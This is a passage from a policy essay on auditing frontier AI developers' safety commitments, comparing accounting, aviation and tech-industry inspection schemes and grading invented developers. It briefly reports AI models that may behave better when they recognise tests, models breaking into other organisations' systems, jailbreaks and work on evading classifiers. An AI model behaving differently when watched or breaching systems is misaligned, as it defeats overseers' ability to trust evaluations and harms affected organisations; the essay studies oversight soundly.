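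Some of the best evidence that inspections work comes from comparing countries that allowed them with countries that did not. Foreign firms that audit US-listed companies are also subject to inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but some governments, including China's, blocked these inspections for years. In a 2016 paper in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in the client's controls. The countries also differed in other ways, but the comparison is more convincing than a firm's own account of its progress.

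Clients also pay attention to the results. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and they called its inspection reports an important consideration in judging their auditors, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. Cohn's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (2026) reported that the six largest firms had better results in August 2026 than before. Better results can come from better audits, but also from a change in what inspectors choose to look at.

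Firms have also tried to cheat. Former PCAOB employees helped KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and KPMG staff went back over some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019. KPMG evidently cared a great deal about its inspection results, but it found a way to improve them without improving the rest of its audits.

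The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, has set out plans to revamp the inspection programme, according to Cohn's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026). Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities* (2026) describes a possible shift towards inspecting firms' quality controls. The old peer reviewers also concentrated on quality controls, but they had neither the PCAOB's powers nor its independent funding.

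Firms that audit private companies still undergo peer review, according to The CPA Journal's *Is Peer Review Having a Mid-Life Crisis?* (2021). *Peer review is under fire. Don't let it collapse*, published by MACPA, a state association of accountants, reports that two federal bodies were finding many more unacceptable audits than peer reviewers were.

### Airlines and the countries that license them

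Aviation has separate programmes for examining governments and companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, audits national aviation authorities. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, runs audits of individual airlines.

| | ICAO's audits of states | IATA's audits of airlines |
|---|---|---|
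| Who examines? | ICAO staff and experts on loan from member states | Auditors approved by IATA |
| Who pays? | Mainly ICAO, from member states' contributions | The airline |
| What do they examine? | Laws, staffing, licensing and inspections | Flight operations, maintenance, training, cargo and other parts of the business |
| What can the public see? | A percentage score in each area, and any urgent safety concern | Whether the airline is on the register |
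| What can a bad result cost? | Other countries may restrict the state's airlines | A place on the register, IATA membership and some partnerships with other airlines |

ICAO began its compulsory audits in 1999. An audit consists of several hundred questions, such as whether the state's aviation authority has enough qualified inspectors, and the state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. A missing form lowers the score as much as a missing inspector, so ICAO also publishes a separate warning when a state creates an immediate risk by letting an airline or other licence holder operate without meeting minimum requirements.

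Thailand received such a warning in June 2015, after an audit in January found serious problems with how it certified airlines. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can bar it from flying to their countries. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new flights by Thai carriers. In December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and began recertifying its international airlines from scratch. ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017.

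The Thai government had a strong reason to act because the restrictions hurt its airlines and tourist industry, whereas a poor Basel grade carries no such penalty.

IATA's programme dates from 2003, and airlines have to pass its audit to become or remain members. For most of the programme's history, each airline chose an auditing company from IATA's approved list. Airlines repeat the audit about every two years and must correct any failure to meet a mandatory standard before they can join or stay on the register. Because the register lists only airlines that passed, a passenger cannot tell whether an airline met every standard initially or needed months of corrections. An airline that is missing may have failed or may never have applied. Other airlines can see the full report only with the audited airline's permission.

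The two programmes can give very different impressions of the same country. Thai Airways was an IATA member in 2015 and so had to pass IATA's audit, while ICAO was warning about the authority that licensed it. A good airline can have a poor regulator, so a country's result is a bad guide to a particular company's, and vice versa.

According to IATA, registered airlines had about 0.8 accidents per million flights from 2017 to 2021, compared with about 2.4 for other airlines. Some of this gap must reflect which airlines apply. A large carrier with new aircraft, in a country with a good aviation authority, would probably have been safer than other airlines even without the audit, and would also find the audit easier to pass. Countries with higher ICAO scores also tend to have safer airlines, but those countries are often richer and have better airports and air traffic control.

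Accidents are also too rare to show whether a particular audit worked. An airline with 100,000 flights a year and one accident per million flights would have an accident about once a decade. Five years without an accident after an audit would be unsurprising whether or not the audit had made the airline safer.

### Technology companies and government demands

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is the closest of these examples to AI, and some of its member companies also develop AI. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human-rights groups, academics and investors. Yahoo had drawn heavy criticism for giving Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison the journalist Shi Tao. Members promise to respect users' freedom of expression and privacy when governments ask them to remove content or hand over data. Facebook, now Meta, joined in 2013, and several telecommunications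 companies followed.

Every few years, each company hires and pays an assessor from a list that GNI has approved. The assessor first examines the company's policies and how it applies them, such as who decides on police requests and when the company's lawyers get involved. The assessor then looks at particular cases to see whether staff followed the policies. The company may withhold some information, including legal advice, trade secrets and anything the law forbids it to share.

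The assessor reports the findings, but GNI's board decides whether the company has passed. Companies hold half of the board's ordinary seats, and human-rights groups, investors and academics share the rest. The board judges whether the company is "making good-faith efforts" to carry out the principles, "with improvement over time". This wording allows for companies that start from different positions. It also makes it hard to fail, because a company can have serious shortcomings and still be making an effort.

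The assessors' reports are not public. GNI publishes the board's conclusion about each company and a general account of the assessments, with examples that often do not name the company or country. Every company passed in the three rounds that ended in 2014, 2016 and 2020. GNI could have put a company that failed under special review and eventually ended its membership. But companies can also leave voluntarily, and many large technology companies never joined.

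The law prevented technology companies from discussing many of American intelligence agencies' demands for data, even with their assessors. This limitation became obvious in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much data the agencies were obtaining from the companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had helped to found GNI, resigned that October because it was no longer confident that the companies were free to tell other members what they were doing.

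The board announced in July 2016 that Yahoo had passed its second assessment. That October, Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming emails on behalf of American intelligence officials. Yahoo called the report misleading. If the report was right and the order to search was secret, even a careful assessor probably had no way to find out about it.

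There is little independent evidence of GNI's effect. Companies have described changing their procedures after assessments, and human-rights groups have gained regular access to people inside the companies. Ranking Digital Rights has often given GNI members high marks for governance, but one of its indicators rewards companies for taking part in such initiatives. Stronger evidence would require comparing how members and similar non-members handled the same government's demands, but most of those demands are confidential.

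### What do the stronger schemes have in common?

| Scheme | Who usually chooses the reviewer? | What does the public learn about a named firm? | Who can make a bad result costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | INPO | Nothing | The utility's board and its insurer, with the NRC in the background |
| Accounting peer review | The reviewed firm | The reviewer's opinion | Clients and the AICPA |
| PCAOB | The PCAOB | Faults in particular audits, and uncorrected weaknesses in quality controls | The PCAOB, the SEC and clients |
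| IATA | For most of its history, the airline | Whether the airline is on the register | IATA and partner airlines |
| GNI | The company | Whether the board thinks it has passed | GNI, by ending its membership |

A scheme's strength seems to depend mainly on whether its results reach somebody who can act on them. INPO's results reach an insurer and, if a plant breaks the rules, a regulator. The PCAOB can act on its own findings, much as a bank supervisor can. GNI has no organisation behind it that can act on its results. Publication does not separate the stronger schemes from the weaker ones. INPO keeps its ratings secret and still seems to have influenced how utilities run their plants. The AICPA published its opinions, which small firms' clients used, but the largest firms kept passing.

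Independence from the reviewed company also seems to matter, and it depends on more than who pays. INPO relies on its members' dues, as the Public Oversight Board did. But utilities cannot easily choose a more lenient reviewer, and a utility that left INPO would have to explain why to its insurer. The accountants, by contrast, could select the reviewing firm and stop paying for a particular inquiry.

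How well a review works also depends on what the reviewers can see. INPO's reviewers watch people at work, including during emergencies the reviewers simulate, while the accountants' peer reviewers mostly read files the firm itself had prepared. GNI's assessors can examine real cases, but not the secret ones that critics worry about most. Even good access is not enough on its own. Deloitte's review of Andersen examined the office that had audited Enron, and Deloitte still passed the firm.

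Nuclear operators may have more to lose from each other's mistakes than audit firms do. A serious accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them, whereas the clients of a disgraced audit firm still need an auditor and will hire one of its competitors. If this is the real reason for INPO's success, its methods might work less well in an industry where firms have less to lose from each other's mistakes.

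Evidence from four industries is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. The PCAOB differs from the old peer reviews in its powers, funding, staff and choice of audits, all of which changed at about the same time, so its record does not show which change mattered most. Unplanned reactor shutdowns, lost audit clients and air accidents cannot be compared on one scale, and for GNI there is hardly anything to measure. These schemes are also well known and lasted long enough to be studied. Others that collapsed early might point to different conditions, or show that some schemes failed even though they met all of the conditions identified here.

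## How could a Basel-style grade be given to a company's commitment?

At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Suppose a review team does a Basel-style assessment of how well Tarn, an invented developer that released three models last year, has kept that promise. The team could use much of the Basel procedure, but it would lack a common standard and a common unit for measuring how much a deviation matters.

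### Choosing the text

A Basel team compares a country's rules with one detailed text that all the members agreed on. Tarn's reviewers would need two texts. The Seoul commitments are the same for every signatory but do not specify which tests a company should run. Tarn's framework specifies the tests, but Tarn wrote it itself. The reviewers could check the framework against the Seoul commitments, and then Tarn's conduct against the framework.

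Parts of the Seoul text are specific enough to compare with a company's framework line by line. According to AGORA's copy, a company should explain how it chose its thresholds, give examples of situations that would pose an intolerable risk, and monitor how close its models are to a breach. But the text does not list the risks that need a threshold, so a framework that ignored cyberattacks would not clearly deviate from it.

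Companies also set different thresholds for dangerous capabilities in the policies that METR compared in December 2025. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons covers meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools they had in 2021. G42's threshold covers help for someone with only introductory biology experience. One of Meta's scenarios involves small groups with low or moderate skills who can consistently carry out complex laboratory work. The same model could reach one of these thresholds but not another.

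Companies can also change their own frameworks, whereas a country that misses a Basel requirement cannot solve the problem by rewriting the requirement. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found, among other lapses, that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). The new version of its policy extended the interval to six months. The delay hardly mattered, and Anthropic had a reasonable motive for the change, which was to avoid rushed testing.

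To count a national rule, the Basel Committee wants its substance to be "expected to remain in force for the foreseeable future". This condition would be hard for many AI frameworks to meet. Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, although several of the changes were small and some strengthened outside review. If the reviewers excluded every framework that a company could amend, they would have nothing to grade. They could instead judge each decision by the version in force on the day it was made, and list separately every change that weakened the framework. A breach by Tarn would then still count if Tarn edited its policy afterwards.

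Reviewers also have to pick the right document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) leaves legal requirements, such as California's SB 53, to separate compliance frameworks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. A reviewer who mistook the compliance framework for the Seoul framework could miss some of what Anthropic had promised.

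Dividing the promise into components is easier. The Seoul text suggests four: setting thresholds, testing models against them, keeping risks below them, and deciding whether to proceed.

### Evidence from inside the company

The reviewers could grade Tarn's thresholds by reading its framework, much as a Basel team reads a country's rules. The other three components concern what Tarn did. For testing, the reviewers would need dated logs that identify the exact version of the model. For safeguards, they would need records of when each one was running and for which users. For a decision to release a model, they would need the documents that managers had at the time, the minutes, and interviews with staff, including anyone who disagreed. Interviews matter because a company can write minutes afterward that make a decision look more orderly than it was, and staff may know about tests that were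 never recorded.

Published documents can be badly wrong about a company's conduct even when the company is trying to be open. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this lapse in a risk report and downgraded its February verdict. San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved about 50,000 people working for outside contractors. Anthropic rechecked the exchanges and found 1,197 conversations of possible concern. It reviewed the relevant ones by hand and said that none had clearly given anyone significant help towards a weapon.

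Anthropic had believed this safeguard was active. A reviewer who relied on its documents in February 2026 would probably have graded the safeguard compliant, and only a check of the traffic could have shown otherwise.

Some of the records needed to grade a commitment may not exist. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development, which suggests that it did not yet have them all. Basel assessors rarely face this problem, because the laws they review are public. Counting a missing log as a breach would punish poor record-keeping as though it were dangerous conduct, but counting it as compliance would give a company a reason to keep fewer logs. Tarn's reviewers would therefore need an additional result, "cannot tell", and would have to say which evidence was missing.

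Anthropic also commits to hiring an outside party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could establish that the required people approved a risk report, but not whether their judgment of the risk was correct.

### Materiality without a capital ratio

Suppose the reviewers find four deviations at Tarn:

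- Its threshold for cyberattacks is "a major increase in cyber risk", with no example and no way to test for it.
- It released its second model nine days before the tests for biological weapons were complete, although its framework requires them before release. The result turned out to be below the threshold.
- Its third model exceeded the biological threshold. Tarn added a filter and released the model, but there is no record that anyone assessed whether the remaining risk was below the threshold. Under the Seoul text, a company proceeds only if it has made that assessment.
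- The filter on the third model then failed for six weeks on one of the routes customers use, which carried 2% of the traffic.

A Basel team would estimate what each deviation did to banks' capital ratios. For Tarn, the closest equivalent is expected harm, meaning the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. If the filter's failure raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, it would add ten expected deaths a year. But if the increase in probability could be 100 times smaller or larger, the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000. Basel assessors can usually calculate the fall in a capital ratio, though they may argue about whether a fall of 0.1 percentage points is limited or significant.

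Estimates for real models have similar problems. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of its quick tests, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available before such trials end.

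Companies therefore often express risk in words. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that, after several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low". Readers can tell that the risk went up, but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the evidence will look better than it should. A bank can also tidy up its accounts for reporting day, but its loans do not change when an examiner looks at them.

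The reviewers could use several rougher measures alongside expected harm.

| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Estimate how much a deviation raises the probability of a disaster, and multiply by the number of deaths | The estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more |
| Help to an attacker | Compare what novices achieve with and without the model | Good trials are slow, and newer models overtake them |
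| Exposure | Count the users, conversations and days without a safeguard | One conversation could matter more than millions of others |
| Remaining protection | Count the other safeguards that would still stop an attacker | Several safeguards can fail for the same reason |

Exposure is the easiest of these to measure, and it resembles the substitutes that Basel assessors use when they lack exact figures. But a low figure can mislead. In Anthropic's case, about one exchange in 111,000 belonged to a conversation that needed a closer look, if each conversation is counted once. The danger still depends on what the worst of those conversations contained.

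The Basel Committee's rules on materiality allow assessors to find "no impact" when an impact is very unlikely. That would be a poor rule for AI, because the Seoul thresholds exist mainly to prevent disasters that are unlikely in any one year. Another Basel rule suits AI well. When assessors cannot calculate the effect of a deviation, they consider how much uncertainty it creates about a bank's capital. By that standard, Tarn's late test matters despite its good result, because for nine days Tarn was selling a model without knowing whether it had reached the threshold.

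For Tarn, looking ahead to the next model is more useful than looking ahead three years, as Basel assessors do. A safeguard that fails harmlessly on today's model could fail on a much more capable one within months.

### From the cut-off date to a grade

Suppose Tarn receives the draft findings in February and the cut-off date is 31 March. Before then, it publishes a better cyber threshold, with an example and a test. As in a Basel assessment, this counts as a correction. A company can make one more easily than a country can because no parliament has to vote on it. To prevent Tarn from withdrawing the improvement in April, the reviewers could make the credit conditional on Tarn keeping the new threshold until the next review.

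Tarn also changes its framework to allow tests to finish up to 14 days after a release. The reviewers ignore this change when they grade last year's late test, and they list it among the changes that weakened the framework.

The cut-off date does not work for conduct. Tarn can repair its filter and write the missing assessment, and the report should mention both, but it has already released the models. If later repairs erased earlier breaches, a company could ignore its promises all year and fix the problems just before the cut-off.

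The result might look like this.

| Component | What the reviewers find | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Vague cyber threshold, corrected before the cut-off date | Published framework | Compliant |
| Testing models | One of three models released nine days before a test was complete | Test logs and release dates | Largely compliant |
| Keeping risks below the thresholds | Filter off for six weeks on 2% of one model's traffic | Traffic records | Largely compliant |
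| Deciding whether to proceed | Model over the threshold released without an assessment of the remaining risk | Decision records and interviews | Partially non-compliant |
| **Overall** | | | **Partially non-compliant** |

*An illustration with an invented company. No official body gives such grades.*

The procedure for the overall grade needs some adjustment because Tarn has no deviations that the reviewers can measure reliably, which leaves the grade almost entirely to judgement. The limit based on the worst component still applies, and here it rules out anything higher than "largely compliant".

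The reviewers give a lower grade because two of the deviations affect the same model. Tarn had relied on the filter to make its third model safe enough to release, without assessing whether it did, and then the filter failed. Each deviation might have had a limited effect alone, but together they left some customers using a model that exceeded Tarn's own threshold and lacked its main safeguard.

Another team could reasonably give a grade of "largely compliant", because only 2% of the traffic was affected and nobody found any harmful use. Unlike Basel assessors, the first reviewers of AI companies would have no earlier reports to help settle such a disagreement.

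### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that earlier versions described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. However, a footnote in the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

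Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, promises a delay in only two situations, both involving models that can dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

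Outside these situations, Anthropic is free to pause but has not promised to. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic could keep to that statement by considering a pause and deciding against it.

The new policy also changed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept a more demanding one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. A reviewer should list this change as a weakening, although the timing does not prove that Anthropic wanted to avoid the lower threshold, and the company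 had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Anthropic's main reason for the new policy is that overall risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic also argued that unclear test results made it hard to persuade others to act, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to announce that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could mean a costly pause.

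Critics object that the new policy leaves too much to Anthropic's own judgement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the company has basically given up hard barriers to releasing models in favour of arguments that it finds reasonable. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have sent governments a credible warning, while a report that admits high risk and defends the release anyway would cause much less alarm. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports and goals that came with it. On balance they still prefer the change, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep.

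Anthropic also set itself public safety goals and reports on whether it has met them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one of them in October 2026, nearly three months early, by developing an automated method for finding ways around its classifiers. Anthropic made that assessment itself.

A reviewer working from public evidence might reach these results.

| What the reviewer examines | Before version 3.0 | Under version 3.0 |
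|---|---|---|
| Written promise to stop, compared with the Seoul text | Largely compliant, because of the exception for competitors | Partially non-compliant, because the promise covers only two situations |
| Decisions on whether to stop | Cannot tell without internal records | Cannot tell without internal records |
| Biological classifiers in practice | Deviation from May 2025 | Deviation until April 2026 |

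*An illustration, not an official or complete assessment.*

Anthropic could contest the lower grade in the first row. The Seoul text lets companies change their approaches if they publish the changes and the reasons for them, and Anthropic did both. But the text allows changes in how a company meets the commitments, and a promise not to deploy a model in the extreme case looks more like a commitment than a way of meeting one. In Basel, the Policy and Standards Group could clarify this. The Seoul commitments have no such body, so a careful reviewer would publish both readings.

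In its new Risk Reports, Anthropic explains every three to six months why it considers its models safe enough. These reports would not raise the grade, because Basel assessors give no credit for strictness in other areas. That seems right here too, since reporting candidly on a model's dangers does not reduce them.

Anthropic's conduct may have changed less than its written commitment. In 2026 it paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks after its models had got into other organisations' systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. thezvi reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also cites the delay of its Mythos model as evidence that the company will make sacrifices for safety. Both cases suggest that Anthropic will sometimes stop without having promised to. Neither shows what it would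 do if stopping meant losing its place to a competitor, a case the old pledge covered but the new one does not.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework would make a good grade easier to get if a reviewer compared the company's conduct only with that framework, but it would lower the grade if the reviewer used the Seoul text as the standard.

### Can a strict company score worse?

Suppose a second invented developer, Fen, releases a model with exactly the same abilities as Tarn's third model.

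| | Tarn | Fen |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | The model seriously helps someone with basic training | The model designs and makes a weapon without human help |
| Does the model reach it? | Yes | No |
| Safeguard the framework requires | A filter | None |
| Deviations | Missing assessment, and a filter that failed for six weeks | None |
| Grade | Partially non-compliant | Compliant |

Fen explains its threshold, gives an example and tests the model properly, so it meets the Seoul text. Yet none of its customers has a filter, while nearly all of Tarn's do. A single grade would make Fen's product look safer than Tarn's when it is more dangerous. It would also give Tarn a reason to adopt Fen's threshold before the next review.

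A common minimum threshold would solve much of this problem, as the 3% minimum does for the leverage ratio, but companies and governments have not agreed on one. The EU's Code of Practice is a partial solution. METR notes that a signatory's risk levels must be measurable, and at least one must be a level its model has not yet reached. Fen's threshold could meet both requirements. A level that no model is close to reaching may be easier to defend on paper than one that forces the company to act.

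Without a common minimum, the reviewers could publish two grades, one for how demanding a company's promises are and one for whether it keeps them. Tarn would get a high grade for its promises and a low one for keeping them, and Fen would get the opposite. The grade for the promises would be more open to dispute, because the reviewers would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which the Seoul text leaves to the companies. Outsiders can attempt such a grade, as SaferAI has done by scoring companies' frameworks.

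A single grade is easier to put in a headline than two, and it is useful because a customer or company director may read it but ignore a long report. But readers can infer more than the evidence supports, even from the grade for keeping promises. A developer whose models have never come near its thresholds has never had to choose between stopping and breaking its promise. "Compliant" would be accurate for that company, but it would reveal little about what the company would do if a model reached a threshold. The reviewers should therefore state next to the grade whether the promise to stop has ever applied.

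## Who should review AI developers, and who should review the reviewers?

The team grading Tarn would need access to its logs and minutes, people who could understand them, and enough independence to give a poor grade. Five arrangements could supply such a team. Developers could review one another, or each could hire its own reviewers. A public body could license private auditors or send its own inspectors. Finally, each country could have a body that examines companies, while an international group reviews those bodies, as in banking.

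| | Other developers | Reviewers the company hires | Licensed private auditors | Government inspectors | National bodies under international review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The reviewers' own employers | The company, or the reviewer's donors | The company, directly or through a common fund | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Each country, for its own body |
| Who decides on access? | The company, within the group's rules | The company | The law | The law | The law in each country |
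| Who sees trade secrets? | Competitors | A contractor | A licensed auditor | Officials | Mostly officials of one country |
| Competition law | Serious risk | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Skilled staff | Many, but busy building models | Few | Few | Few, and public salaries are low | Few, and the international group needs some too |
| Which foreign developers? | Any that join | Any that agree | Those doing business in the country | Those doing business in the country | Those with an examiner at home, or doing business in a member country |
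| What can a bad finding cost? | Membership of the group | Whatever the company has agreed to | Action by the public body | Orders, fines or a ban | The same, plus pressure on a weak national body |

### Developers reviewing one another

One argument for having AI developers review each other is that people who have trained a frontier model know which tests are easy to pass and where monitoring tends to fail, and few people outside the industry do. Developers also share some of the damage when one of them has an accident, because governments may respond by restricting them all. And reviewers bring useful ideas back to their own employers, which is one reason nuclear operators lend staff to review each other's plants.

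Anthropic and OpenAI tried reviewing each other on a small scale in August 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users wanted help with something harmful. OpenAI found Anthropic's Claude 4 models weaker at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic also reported that two of OpenAI's reasoning models were aligned at least as well as its own, so it was evidently not just trying to make a competitor look bad. But the companies tested models that were already on sale, and neither saw the records that would show whether the other had kept its safety commitments.

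A fuller review would expose a lot of confidential information, and competition law limits what rivals can share. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition. Suppose Fen's engineers review Tarn and learn that its next model is three months late. Fen could then delay its own model or raise its prices. If several developers together told Tarn to postpone a release, a court might treat that as an agreement to keep a product off the market.

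Supporters can answer that a permanent secretariat could hold the sensitive material and show visiting reviewers only what they need. The reviewers could also agree not to work on competing projects for a time. These precautions would do more to protect release dates and prices than training methods, because reviewers may need to understand those methods and would still remember them afterward.

Many developers also have a financial interest in each other. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Seoul commitments and have all invested in Anthropic. A rule as strict as the Basel Committee's would bar all four from assessing Anthropic.

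### Reviewers the company hires

A company can hire a reviewer without waiting for a law, and its staff may speak more freely to an outsider who cannot fine their employer. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) set out how such a review could work. They argue that people follow rules more carefully when they expect a review, and that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior managers. A review can also reassure competitors. Some frameworks define acceptable risk partly by what other companies have released, so a developer that trusts its rivals' safeguards has less reason to weaken its own.

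Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer: the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), organisations that evaluate AI models, consulting firms, AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms. None is strong in every respect. They rate the Big Four highly for risk management, compliance reviews, reputation and handling secrets, but low for AI expertise. They rate evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research highly for AI expertise, but these organisations had never done a compliance review. They therefore favour combining an accounting firm with AI specialists, although it may then be unclear which firm is responsible for a mistake.

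The paper sorts evidence into four levels, which Tarn's case can illustrate. Structural evidence, such as board minutes and organisation charts, might show that Tarn requires a risk assessment before each release. Procedural evidence, such as approval emails, might show that nobody sent an approval for the third model. Operational evidence includes interviews, where an engineer could explain why. Technical evidence, such as system logs, would show that the filter on that model was off for six weeks. Reviewers learn more at each successive level, but they also see more secrets and take up more of the staff's time.

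Homewood and colleagues combine these options into three packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four levels |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
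| What selected outsiders, such as governments, learn | Nothing more | A summary report | Detailed results |
| If the company does not comply | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A minimalist review of Tarn would probably catch only the vague cyber threshold, and Tarn could still announce that a leading accounting firm had reviewed it. In the more ambitious and comprehensive packages, reviewers would also turn vague promises into specific controls. For example, if a company promised to keep a safety argument up to date after release, reviewers might check that two named employees monitor the argument and that the company reviews the threats every quarter.

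The main objection is that a reviewer who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing a reviewer that sells the company nothing else. They add that large auditors have a reputation to protect. But Arthur Andersen also had a reputation to protect, as did the other large firm whose reviewers passed it.

Homewood and colleagues also take leaks seriously, citing a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviewers can reduce this risk by reading documents in a secure room, with a record of every file they open. It is harder to protect employees who keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. Anonymous interviews help, but in a small team a manager may guess who said what.

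### What became of the September pledges?

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access" to its internal systems.

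Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such evaluators can follow decisions inside a developer, speak directly to employees and "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments", which would be a compliance review. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

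It is unclear whether Accenture counts as an independent reviewer. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day Anthropic announced that it had picked Accenture as an evaluator, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence requires. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers and no pay that depends on their findings. The joint business group seems to conflict with the first condition.

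In Anthropic's defence, few independent organisations could supply hundreds of people quickly, and Anthropic has said that pooled or government sources should eventually fund evaluators. The deal is also non-exclusive, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Anthropic can add other evaluators. One candidate is METR, which would use its own funds and takes no money from AI companies, although critics question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

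Publication soon became a point of dispute. Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. This would be a change from June, when METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

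In October OpenAI also dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to talk to a reviewer.

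On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with interviews limited to employees OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
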